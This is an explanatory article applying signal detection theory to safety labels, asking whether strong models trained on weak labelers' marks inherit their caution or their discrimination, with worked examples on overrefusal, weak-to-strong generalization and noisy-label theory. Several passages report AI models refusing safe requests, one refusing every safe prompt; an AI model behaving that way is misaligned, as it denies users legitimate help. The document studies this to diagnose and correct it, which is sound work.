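# Do strong models inherit a weak labeler's caution or only its ability to tell safe from unsafe?

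## Caution and discrimination as two separate properties of a safety labeler

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could lead to harm and to answer the rest. This training needs example requests labeled safe or unsafe. The labeler may be a paid annotator or another language model, often a smaller and cheaper one. A more capable model, the student, then learns from thousands of these labels. A labeler that is less capable than its student is called a weak labeler.

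Students of this kind often refuse many safe requests, a behavior usually called overrefusal. For example, one may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task, because of the word "kill". *XSTest* (2023), a test suite built around safe requests that look alarming, calls this behavior "exaggerated safety".

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case at OpenAI. Experienced annotators rated four candidate answers to each of several thousand safety-related prompts. The first model trained on this data earned a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. The fault lay more in the make-up of the data than in anyone's judgment. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal that an annotator ranked low, so the reward model (the component that scores answers during training)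 was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The team added bad refusals and trained again. In a human evaluation, the second model still refused about 15% of safe prompts, compared with about 2% for a model trained with no safety data.

That 15% could reflect either of two faults in the annotators' labels. The annotators may have needed very little evidence of harm to prefer a refusal, in which case the model learned their caution, or they may have been unable to tell some safe requests from unsafe ones, in which case it learned their confusion. Mu and colleagues point toward caution when they warn that vague instructions leave annotators to rely on personal biases, but the refusal figures are not enough to confirm this. A developer can correct a cautious labeler just by changing its threshold for refusal, but a confused labeler needs better information, because changing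 its threshold only reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory measures each of these faults separately. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates its modern form to the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychophysicists arrived at it almost simultaneously. Researchers have since applied it to recognition memory, medical images and airport baggage screening, where people must answer yes or no based on uncertain evidence.

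Suppose the labeler forms an impression of how harmful each request is, and let a single number, x, be the strength of that impression. Unsafe requests produce higher values on average, but the values vary. The question about the Python process sounds more harmful than it is, and a request for malware may be worded like a homework exercise. Over many requests, the values form two overlapping bell curves, one for safe requests and one for unsafe requests. In the standard version, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement.

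The labeler marks a request as unsafe when x is above a cut-off. An unsafe request above the cut-off is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A safe request above the cut-off is a false alarm (for a model that answers users, a false refusal), and one below it is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the fraction of unsafe requests marked unsafe, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of safe requests marked unsafe. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct acceptance rate is one minus the false alarm rate, so only two of the four rates are independent.

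There are also two unknowns. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the peaks. If the safe curve peaks at −d′/2 and the unsafe curve at +d′/2, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Write z for the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Solving the two equations gives

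d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, collect the formulas for this task and related ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply them to refusals, treating an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the positive response. Under this convention, a negative c means caution, since the labeler refuses on little evidence that a request is unsafe. Psychologists call a criterion "liberal" when the observer readily answers yes, so in their terms a cautious labeler is liberal.

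Criterion values can also be misread because sources set zero at different points. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the cut-off from the peak of the no-signal curve, which gives a number larger by d′/2 than the c defined above. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* calls a criterion measured Landy's way "absolute" and one measured like c "relative".

### A cautious labeler and a neutral one

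Suppose a labeler marks 89.4% of unsafe requests and 40.1% of safe ones as unsafe. The corresponding z-scores are z(0.894) = 1.25 and z(0.401) = −0.25. Its discrimination is therefore d′ = 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and its caution is c = −½ (1.25 − 0.25) = −0.5. The negative value means that the cut-off is half a standard deviation to the cautious side of the midpoint.

If the cut-off moves to the midpoint and nothing else changes, the curves are still 1.5 apart, but the hit rate falls to 0.773 and the false alarm rate to 0.227. This neutral labeler catches fewer unsafe requests and wrongly flags fewer safe ones, but its ability to tell them apart is unchanged.

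Slide the cut-off through every possible position and the pair of rates traces a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical. Its equation is

hit rate = Φ(z(false alarm rate) + d′)

Both labelers lie on the curve for d′ = 1.5, with the cautious one further up and to the right. A labeler with greater discrimination lies on a curve that bows closer to the top left corner, where a labeler would catch every unsafe request and refuse no safe ones. A labeler with no discrimination lies on the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false alarm rate.

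The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes discrimination across all cut-offs. Landy shows that it equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe request has a higher x than a randomly drawn safe one. Chance performance is 0.5. For equal-variance normal curves, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.856 for both the cautious and the neutral labeler.

### Why accuracy and refusal rates mislead

Most published figures on refusal are single percentages. The table adds two more hypothetical labelers to show what can be missing from such a figure. The accuracy values assume that half of the requests are unsafe.

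| Labeler | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.894 | 0.401 | 74.7% | 0.856 |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 77.3% | 0.856 |
| Slightly less discerning | 1.33 | 0 | 0.747 | 0.253 | 74.7% | 0.826 |
| Confused | 0.5 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 59.9% | 0.638 |

The cautious labeler has the same accuracy as the slightly less discerning one, but its errors come from a displaced cut-off rather than from curves that lie closer together. Wixted illustrates the distinction with a memory test. One participant recognizes 84% of old faces and mistakes 16% of new ones for old. For another, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both discriminate equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, but because their accuracies are 84% and 74%, a researcher might well conclude that the first has the better memory.

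The false alarm rate is also an unreliable measure of caution. The cautious and the confused labeler each refuse 40.1% of safe requests, so a test of overrefusal would score them the same. Yet the confused labeler has a neutral threshold and lets through 40% of unsafe requests, while the cautious one lets through about 11%. Counting refusals over all requests doesn't help either. A labeler with d′ = 0.5 and c = −0.39 marks 65% of an even mix of safe and unsafe requests as unsafe, the same share as the cautious labeler.

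*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures overrefusal as the share of safe prompts that draw a direct or indirect refusal, averaged over two benchmarks of safe prompts. This false alarm rate is useful for estimating how often a model will annoy its users, but it cannot show whether caution or poor discrimination causes the refusals, because the benchmarks contain no unsafe requests. Wixted calls the parallel mistake in psychology, testing people only on items they have already seen, surprisingly common. Tests made up only of unsafe requests have the opposite gap, since a model that refuses nearly everything will score well on them. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology questions, and the model that refused most often declined 95.3% of the riskiest prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones.

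When a labeler refuses everything, even its hit rate and false alarm rate together don't show how well it discriminates. Both rates are 1, and z of 1 is infinite. Analysts get around this with a small correction, such as adding half a case to each of the four outcomes, which gives d′ = 0 if there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. That zero is an artifact, because all ROC curves meet in the top right corner, and a labeler there might have excellent discrimination or none. OpenAI's first model refused every safe prompt and is in this position, so we can't tell from its answers whether it could distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

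Computing d′ from one pair of rates also assumes that the two curves have equal spread, which nothing guarantees for safety judgments. Suppose the unsafe curve has twice the standard deviation of the safe one, and their peaks lie two of the safe curve's standard deviations apart. With the cut-off at the safe peak, the formula gives d′ = 1.0. Moving the cut-off up by one of the safe curve's standard deviations raises d′ to 1.5, even though discrimination has not changed. AUC stays at 0.81 throughout, which is why Wixted recommends it as the more robust measure in applied work. However, AUC requires graded scores or marks made at several different cut-offs. A language model can usually supply a probability for each request, but old yes-or-no marks from human annotators give only one point on the ROC curve, so d′ and c are the best measures available for them.

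### When a low threshold is right

The neutral midpoint is the best place for the cut-off only when safe and unsafe requests are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Caution, a displacement from that midpoint, therefore need not be a defect.

Consider a request that has produced evidence x. Refusing it is a mistake if it is safe, and answering it is a mistake if it is unsafe. Refusal has the lower expected cost when

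P(unsafe given x) × cost of a miss > P(safe given x) × cost of a false refusal

By Bayes' rule, each of these probabilities is proportional to how common that kind of request is, times how likely such a request is to produce x. Rearranging gives a rule about the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier x is from an unsafe request than from a safe one. The labeler should refuse whenever the ratio exceeds

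β = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss]

Landy derives the same rule in a more general form, with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. Under this rule, the best threshold in the equal-variance model is c = ln β / d′. When β is below 1, c is negative and caution is the right choice.

Suppose 1,000 requests come in, 100 of them unsafe, and a miss does twenty times the harm of a false refusal. Then β = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and for a labeler with d′ = 1.5 the best c is −0.53, which is almost exactly the cautious labeler's c. The cautious labeler misses about 11 unsafe requests and refuses 361 safe ones, for a total harm of about 570, counting a false refusal as 1. The neutral labeler misses 23 and refuses 204, for a total of about 660. The cautious labeler therefore does less harm, even though it is right on only 63% of these requests and the neutral one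 is right on 77%.

If a miss is only five times as bad as a false refusal, the order reverses and the neutral labeler does better, with a total of about 320 against 410 for the cautious one. The best cut-off is now on the permissive side, at c = +0.39. Whether a threshold is too low therefore depends partly on values and on who is asking, not only on the labeler's marks.

The right cut-off also depends on the mix of requests, so one that is reasonable for the training data can be much too low for requests from the public. In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts to refuse outright and prompts to answer. On an even mix, the cautious labeler's cut-off is right if a miss is about twice as bad as a false refusal, which many people would accept. If one request in ten is unsafe, the same cut-off is right only if a miss is about nineteen times as bad.

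Human labelers probably do not calculate β. Landy gives the example of a baggage screener, for whom a missed bomb is a catastrophe and a false alarm means only a second look at a suitcase. Those consequences favor a low cut-off, but the low base rate of bombs favors a high one. When experimenters vary base rates or payoffs, people tend to move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, and they do poorly when one kind of case is rare. A labeler's threshold may be a habit as easily as a considered policy.

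### A student more capable than its labeler

It is uncertain whether a student inherits its labeler's caution, because a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. When GPT-4 learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. The hopeful explanation is that the large model already has a good grasp of the concept, and the weak labels only need to point to it. But training rewards agreement with the labels, so a capable student may also learn to predict its labeler's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong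 Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis that traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective.

A gain in accuracy does not show which of the two properties a student inherited. Suppose a student of the cautious labeler keeps d′ at 1.5 but returns to a neutral threshold. Its accuracy on an even mix is 77.3%, up from the labeler's 74.7%. This is weak-to-strong generalization by the definition above, even though the student tells safe from unsafe no better than its labeler did. A student whose d′ rises is harder to describe, because "the same threshold" can then mean several things.

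In an experiment close to this question, Mu and colleagues held the student's size fixed and varied the model that graded its answers during training, from far weaker than the student to stronger. On a hand-labeled set, the smallest grader correctly judged 44% of simple statements about answers, and the largest 94%. As the graders grew, the students' safety scores stayed about constant and their overrefusal fell. With small graders, training seemed mainly to encourage refusal.

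Poor discrimination in the grader may not be the only cause of the overrefusal, because under the formulas a change in the false alarm rate alone shifts both discrimination and caution. If the hit rate stays at 0.90 while the false alarm rate drops from 0.30 to 0.10, d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.6 and c rises from −0.38 to 0. These rates are only an illustration, because the safety score in the experiment counted answers free of disallowed content, not refusals.

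## What "the same threshold" means when the student is stronger

Once a student separates safe from unsafe requests better than its labeler, it cannot keep the labeler's threshold in every sense at once. The cautious labeler from earlier has d′ = 1.5 and c = −0.5, and half of the requests are unsafe. If a student trained on its labels reaches d′ = 3, the student's curves lie twice as far apart as the labeler's, and at least four different cut-offs on them could reasonably count as "the same" as the labeler's.

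| What the student keeps | Student's c | Hit rate | False refusal rate | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, β | −0.25 | 96.0% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| Criterion, c | −0.50 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 4.5 |
| Share of requests flagged | −0.98 | 99.3% | 30.2% | 19 |
| Cut point on a severity scale, c/d′ | −1.00 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 20 |
| Nothing (a neutral student) | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 1 |

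The student's cut-off is the best one only if a miss is as bad as the number of false refusals in the last column. For the labeler's cut-off, that number is 2.1.

### Four versions of one threshold

A student that keeps β keeps the labeler's trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. The labeler's ln β is c × d′ = −0.75, so a student with d′ = 3 must have c = −0.75/3 = −0.25. The student moves toward neutral because fewer requests look ambiguous to it, so it needs less caution. A weaker judge with the same trade-off would move further from neutral. At d′ = 0.5, it would need c = −1.5 and would refuse 89% of safe requests. A developer should compare β when the labeler's caution reflects a considered view of how bad each kind of mistake is, and the student ought to respect that view. β is a misleading measure of strictness, and Waldmann and Göttert argue that psychologists should keep it only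 as a likelihood ratio.

Many psychologists prefer c for measuring bias, partly because, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, a change in d′ alters β but not c. A developer can also use c to work out how far to move the student's cut-off to make it neutral. But a student with the labeler's c behaves as if a miss were 4.5 times as bad as a false refusal, which gives misses more relative weight than the labeler did.

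Someone who staffs a review queue may care only about the share of requests flagged. The labeler flags 65% of an even mix of safe and unsafe requests. To match that, a student that flags every unsafe request must also refuse 30% of the safe ones. Both percentages depend on the mix. If one request in ten is unsafe, the labeler flags 45%, and a student that matches it refuses 39% of the safe requests.

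In the remaining version, the student starts refusing at the same kind of request as the labeler. Suppose the typical safe request sits at 0 on a severity scale and the typical unsafe one at 6. The labeler's readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 4, and the student's have a standard deviation of 2. The labeler's cut-off is 1, which is half a standard deviation below the midpoint of 3. If the student also refuses everything that reads above 1, its cut-off is a full standard deviation below the midpoint, so its c is −1.0. The ratio c/d′ is −1/3 for both. This version applies when the student is meant to enforce the same written policy as the labeler. The student's better discrimination then lowers the false refusal rate only from 40% to 31%.

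All five students in the table refuse fewer safe requests than the labeler, so a drop in false refusals does not show that a student has lost the labeler's caution. Researchers could also disagree about a single student if they use different measures. A student that refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones is as cautious as the labeler by c, more cautious by β, and more permissive by severity, since it draws the line at 2 instead of 1. Any claim about inheritance therefore has to include the measure used. If a paper reports both d′ and c, readers can calculate β and the severity threshold.

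The severity version needs an extra assumption, because yes-or-no marks are not enough to locate a judge's cut point on the scale. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* explains that the scale has three unknowns (the distance between typical cases, the noise in the readings and the cut point), while d′ and c are only two measurements. Equal values of c/d′ imply equal cut points only if both judges put the typical safe request and the typical unsafe request in the same places.

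Attention researchers have argued over this ambiguity. In one influential experiment, people reported faint patterns more readily in parts of a screen they weren't attending to, even when d′ was the same there. The experimenters concluded that people apply one fixed cut point to noisier impressions. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model* proves that the data fit equally well if people raise their cut point as the noise grows, as long as they raise it by less than the noise. Later experiments that could distinguish between these explanations supported a flexible cut point.

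The remedy is to test with items graded along a known scale. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a set of 300 safety requests spread across ten topics and five levels of harm. We can estimate a judge's cut point as the level at which it begins to refuse more than half of the requests. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the equivalent point on graded questions about tool use follows c/d′ almost exactly.

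### What a valid comparison needs

The labeler and the student must judge the same requests, because c is measured from the midpoint between the average safe request and the average unsafe request in the test set. Suppose a model refuses anything above 1 on its own evidence scale, measured in standard deviations. If ordinary safe requests center on 0 and blatantly unsafe ones on 3, c is −0.5. If alarming-sounding safe requests that center on 1.5 replace the ordinary ones, c drops to −1.25 and the model looks far more cautious. If the set instead pairs the ordinary safe requests with subtle unsafe ones that center on 1.5, c rises to +0.25, as if the model were permissive, although its cut-off is 1 in all three cases. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria from different benchmarks. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this problem within each model by changing the system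 prompt and keeping the requests fixed.

The reference labels, which settle whether a request is really unsafe, must not come from the labeler. If the labeler's own marks are used as the reference, a student that copies all of them has no misses or false alarms, so it looks neutral however cautious the labeler was. A student that never makes a mistake looks worse, because only 69% of the requests that the cautious labeler flags are truly unsafe, and so are 15% of those it passes. That student gets an apparent hit rate of 69% and an apparent false alarm rate of 15%, which give d′ = 1.5 and c = +0.27. An analyst would wrongly conclude that it discriminates no better than the labeler and is too permissive.

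Both judges should also get the same question and the same answer options. A labeler usually gives a verdict, while a deployed model writes a reply, which may be a clarifying question or a limited, safe form of help. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score clarifying questions as refusals. This scoring would make a student look more cautious than a labeler who had no option to ask.

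A preference for the word "no" can distort c even on a plain yes-or-no question. Asked "Is it safe to answer this request?", a model with this preference will refuse more often, and its c will fall as though it needed less evidence of harm. To control for this, the researcher also asks "Would it be harmful to answer this request?", so that "no" now means the model should answer. A preference for "no" lowers c under the first wording and raises it under the second, while a real threshold affects both alike. If the two values of c are −0.7 and +0.1, their average, −0.3, is the threshold, and half the gap between them, 0.4, is the effect of the preference for "no". Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, adds that "no" is usually also the last option printed, so the order of the options needs to be swapped too, which makes four versions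 of each question.

Strong students often refuse every unsafe request in a test, so their rates need the half-case adjustment, which psychologists call the log-linear correction. An older rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of requests of that kind. In simulations by Hautus, the log-linear estimates of d′ approached the true value faster than the older rule's as trials increased, but substantial bias remained in some conditions even with 400 trials.

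No correction can make up for a small test. Gupta and Tanwisuth had to limit three expensive frontier models to 28–30 requests each. With 15 safe and 15 unsafe requests, a model that makes no errors gets a corrected d′ of 3.7, whatever its true d′. A single false refusal would lower that to 3.2 and shift c from 0 to −0.27. That shift is larger than the difference between a student that keeps β and one that keeps c. Telling those two students apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 160 requests of each kind.

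### When the curves have unequal spread

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers can test the assumption of equal spread with ratings, but not with yes-or-no marks. Each possible cut between ratings gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate. If both curves are normal, plotting the z-scores of the hit rates against those of the false alarm rates produces a straight line. Its slope is the safe curve's standard deviation divided by the unsafe curve's, so equal spread gives a slope of 1.

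*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) ran this test on three language models answering factual questions. It treated correct answers as the signal and the model's log-probability for its answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. The two instruction-tuned models were further from equal spread than the base model. Safety judgments may behave differently, but these results are a reason to check for equal spread before assuming it.

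For a study of inheritance, the danger is that a change of threshold can pass for a change in discrimination. In the earlier example with an unsafe curve twice as wide as the safe one, a student that learned only to refuse sooner would seem to have become worse at telling safe from unsafe. Like AUC, a measure called d_a avoids this error. It uses the slope s:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

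In that example d_a is 1.26 at both cut-offs.

### The decisive experiment

No published study appears to have directly tested which version of the threshold, if any, a stronger student keeps. Such a test would require training one strong student on each of several sets of weak safety labels with equal d′ but different c, then reporting d′ and c for the labeler and every student.

The cleanest way to make the label sets is to have the weak labeler rate each training request once, from 1 (surely safe) to 5 (surely unsafe), and then apply different cut-offs for labeling a request unsafe. Landy describes this method for human observers, with five ratings giving four cut-offs. All four label sets come from the same ratings, so the labeler's underlying ability to tell safe from unsafe cannot differ between them.

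Asking the labeler to be stricter is a less reliable way to change only its criterion. It can work with people. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent. With language models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly move c but also affect d′ somewhat. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is worse. Cacioli tested whether it would shift only the criterion and found that AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15, between the lowest and highest settings.

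Every student should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same requests, with several runs per label set. The researcher should also measure the checkpoint's c before this training, because a strong model that has already had safety training has its own threshold.

Suppose two of the label sets have c = −0.5 and c = +0.5, and the students trained on them both reach d′ = 3. The distance between the students' criteria then identifies what they inherited:

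- If the distance is 0, the students took over none of the difference in caution, and any threshold they share comes from somewhere else.
- A distance of 0.5 means that they kept β.
- A distance of 1 means that they kept c.
- A distance of about 2 means that they kept either the labeler's cut point on the severity scale or the share of requests flagged.

A distance between 0 and 0.5 is partial inheritance under every definition. The definitions predict different distances for full inheritance only because the students discriminate better than the labeler. If the students reached only d′ = 1.5, every definition would predict a distance of 1, and the experiment could not distinguish them.

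Changing the mix of safe and unsafe requests in the training set would help distinguish a student that learns the labeler's threshold on the severity scale from one that learns what share of requests to flag. The labeler flags half of the requests at c = −0.5 when one in five is unsafe, and also at c = 0 when half are unsafe, so students trained on these two sets see the same share of "unsafe" labels. If they refuse equally often on a common test, that suggests they learned the share. If the student trained on the more cautious labels (c = −0.5) still refuses more, it has learned something about the labeler's threshold.

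How well the students tell safe requests from unsafe ones, measured by AUC, matters as much as their thresholds. If AUC is equally high for every label set, a developer can fix an overcautious student by moving its cut-off. If AUC falls as the labels become more cautious or more permissive, one-sided label errors have damaged the student's ability to tell requests apart, and moving the cut-off will not restore it. If every student's AUC stays close to the labeler's, the students may have learned to reproduce the labeler's mistakes, or the task may be too hard for them. Training another student on correct labels would show which explanation is right.

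## What the theory of learning from noisy labels predicts

Until someone runs that experiment, the best predictions come from the statistical theory of learning from noisy labels, which describes what a model learns when some of its training labels are wrong.

The cautious labeler wrongly flags 40.1% of safe requests and misses 10.6% of unsafe ones. Its student could reach d′ = 3 with correct labels. If we assume for now that labels are unlimited and half of the requests are unsafe, the student learns how often the labeler marks each kind of request unsafe. When it has to answer yes or no, it refuses if the labeler marks that kind of request unsafe more than half the time.

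The two error rates are not enough to predict what this student will do. It also matters which requests the labeler gets wrong.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose first that the labeler's chance of mislabeling a request depends only on whether the request is truly safe or unsafe. Statisticians call this class-conditional noise. An annotator who sometimes clicks "unsafe" without reading produces roughly this kind of noise.

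Write ρ0 for the share of safe requests labeled unsafe and ρ1 for the share of unsafe requests labeled safe. Let η be the true probability that a request is unsafe, given everything the student can see in it. An "unsafe" label can arise in two ways. The request may be unsafe and the labeler catches it, with probability (1 − ρ1)η, or it may be safe and the labeler flags it anyway, with probability ρ0(1 − η). Adding the two gives

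P(labeled unsafe) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η

For the cautious labeler this is 0.401 + 0.493η. Even a request that is certainly safe gets an "unsafe" label 40% of the time, so a little real evidence of harm is enough to push the figure past one half. It crosses at

η = (½ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) = 0.099 / 0.493 ≈ 0.20

The student refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove more generally that under class-conditional noise, the best rule for predicting the noisy labels differs from the best rule for predicting the true labels only in its threshold.

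On an even mix of safe and unsafe requests, the log odds of harm equal d′ times the distance from the midpoint, so the student's criterion is c = ln(0.20/0.80)/3 = −0.46. With this criterion, the student refuses 97.5% of unsafe requests and 15% of safe ones. The same student trained on correct labels would refuse 6.7% of safe requests.

That c is close to the labeler's −0.5 only by coincidence. The 20% probability stays fixed as d′ changes, so a student with d′ = 5 would have c = −0.28. A student with the labeler's d′ of 1.5 would have c = −0.92 and refuse 57% of safe requests, many more than the labeler does. The student also gives more weight to misses, because going with the majority label exaggerates the labeler's lean toward refusing. The labeler's cut-off makes sense if a miss is 2.1 times as bad as a false refusal, while the student behaves as if it were 4 times as bad.

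If ρ0 reaches one half, every request gets an "unsafe" label at least half the time, and the student refuses everything. A labeler with d′ = 1.5 reaches this point at c = −0.75, where it flags half of the safe requests and 93% of the unsafe ones. Its labels still help distinguish safe from unsafe requests, and a student trained on them may rank requests very well even though it refuses them all.

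The confused labeler from the start, by comparison, has two error rates of 40.1%, so the crossing point is 0.099/0.198 = 0.5, where it should be. If its errors are random, its student is neutral, with d′ = 3. In this first case, then, the student inherits much of its labeler's caution but none of its difficulty telling safe from unsafe.

### A fixed cut point and a noisy view

Most labelers make more mistakes on borderline requests than on clear ones. Suppose a labeler has a fixed policy of flagging every request above severity k but can estimate severity only roughly.

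On the severity scale from the previous section, safe requests center on 0, unsafe ones on 6, and the labeler's cut point is k = 1. Within each group, true severity has a standard deviation of 2. The student measures severity exactly, so its d′ is 3. The labeler's measurements add an error with a standard deviation of σ = 3.46, so their total standard deviation within each group is √(2² + 3.46²) = 4, and the labeler's error rates are the same as before.

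For a request of true severity s, the chance of an "unsafe" label is

P(labeled unsafe) = Φ((s − k)/σ)

The labeler refuses a typical safe request with probability 39% and a typical unsafe one with probability 93%. The probability is one half at s = k, because the labeler is as likely to read a request at the cut point too high as too low. More noise (a larger σ) makes the curve shallower but doesn't move this crossing point. The student averages over many labels, so it recovers the labeler's policy exactly and applies it without the noise. It refuses every request above severity 1, which is 99.4% of unsafe requests and 31% of safe ones.

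| Source of the labels | Student refuses when the chance of harm exceeds | Student's c | Hit rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious labeler, random errors | 20% | −0.46 | 97.5% | 14.9% |
| Cautious labeler, fixed cut point | 5% | −1.00 | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| Confused labeler, random errors | 50% | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Correct labels | 50% | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% |

The first two students learned from labelers with identical error rates, yet one refuses twice as many safe requests as the other. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that the effect of wrong labels depends on how they are spread over the inputs. Both students tell safe from unsafe much better than their labelers did but are still cautious.

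A developer could find out which case applies by collecting several independent labels for each request. If errors are random, every safe request gets an "unsafe" label about 40% of the time. If the labeler uses a fixed cut point, the rate for safe requests rises with severity, from about 7% at two standard deviations below average severity to about 81% at two standard deviations above.

Changing the training mix also distinguishes the two cases. If only one training request in ten is unsafe, far fewer requests have a 20% chance of being harmful. The student trained by the randomly erring labeler then moves to c = +0.27 and refuses just 4% of safe requests, but it also misses 11% of unsafe ones. The other student still refuses everything above severity 1, because its labeler's cut point does not depend on how common unsafe requests are.

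### When the ranking survives

In both cases the chance of an "unsafe" label rises steadily with the true probability of harm. The student's scores therefore rank requests correctly even though its cut-off is wrong, and a developer can correct the student by moving the cut-off.

For class-conditional noise, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that the AUC measured against noisy labels is a straight-line function of the true AUC. With the cautious labeler's error rates and an even mix, the relation is

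AUC against noisy labels = 0.54 × true AUC + 0.23

A student with d′ = 3 has a true AUC of 0.98 but an AUC of only 0.76 when measured against the noisy labels. For a student with d′ = 1.5, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.69. The noise narrows the gap between the students but doesn't change their order, so the student with the highest AUC on the noisy labels also has the highest true AUC. This holds as long as ρ0 and ρ1 add up to less than 1, since at exactly 1 the labels carry no information.

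Thresholds are less robust. The 2015 paper proves that, if nothing is known about the error rates, only one threshold can be set correctly from noisy labels alone, the one that minimizes the average of the miss rate and the false refusal rate. To find it, the developer sets the cut-off at the overall share of "unsafe" labels instead of at one half. The cautious labeler flags 65% of requests, and a 65% chance of an "unsafe" label corresponds to η = 0.5, so its student becomes neutral. The same rule only moves the student of the labeler with a fixed cut point from c = −1.0 to −0.34, and that student still refuses 12% of safe requests. Other corrections based on these formulas change the training loss, but they also rely on the errors having the assumed form.

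*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), extends the theory to errors that vary from one request to the next. Suppose the labeler gets a particular request wrong with probability f, which is the same whether the request turns out to be safe or unsafe and is always below one half. Then

P(labeled unsafe) − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

The right-hand side has the same sign as η − ½, so a student that follows the majority is neutral, however unevenly the errors are spread. But this holds only for a threshold of one half. A developer who wants to refuse at a 20% chance of harm can't use a single cut-off on the noisy probability, because the cut-off would need to be 0.38 for requests the labeler gets wrong 30% of the time and 0.26 for requests it gets wrong 10% of the time.

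For the ranking to survive, the 2016 paper needs more structure. It proves that order and AUC are safe under three conditions:

- The error rates depend only on a score that ranks requests in the same order as their true probability of harm.
- Errors are most common near η = ½ and become rarer toward either end.
- The miss rate minus the false alarm rate never rises as requests become more harmful.

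The first two conditions describe a careful person who struggles with hard cases. The third holds if the two error rates are constant or equal. The theorem also requires the miss rate and the false alarm rate to add up to less than 1 for every request, which rules out the labeler with a fixed cut point. That labeler reacts only to severity, so at any given severity it flags safe and unsafe requests equally often, and the two rates add up to exactly 1. Its student's ranking is still preserved because Φ always rises.

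In a small test in the 2016 paper, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan flipped the labels of handwritten digits, most often for the digits that were hardest to tell apart, and then trained on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, their preferred algorithm still distinguished sixes from sevens with 95.7% accuracy on correctly labeled test images. With 45% flipped, accuracy fell to 80.9%. The flips were symmetric, so the student had no bias toward either digit to inherit, and the test bears only on the ability to tell the classes apart.

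### Errors that follow a feature the student can see

The ranking can fail even when the errors look mild. In one of the 2016 paper's counterexamples, the labeler's error rate f is half the true probability of harm η, or f = η/2. The chance of an "unsafe" label is then η(3/2 − η), which peaks at η = 0.75 and then falls, so a request certain to be harmful gets the same score as one with a 50% chance of being harmful.

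For safety labels, alarming words are a more likely cause of trouble. Suppose the labeler reacts to words such as "kill" and "attack", and that these words are more common in unsafe requests but far from confined to them:

| Wording | Share of safe requests | Share of unsafe requests | Safe ones flagged | Unsafe ones flagged | Chance of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 42% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.90 to 1.00 |
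| Plain | 58% | 30% | 4% | 65% | 0.04 to 0.65 |

Overall, this labeler has the same error rates as before, about 40% on safe requests and 11% on unsafe ones. The last column comes from applying the class-conditional formula separately to each kind of wording, with η running from 0 to 1. The two ranges don't overlap, so a student that learns these frequencies will score the question about killing a Python process above a politely worded request for malware.

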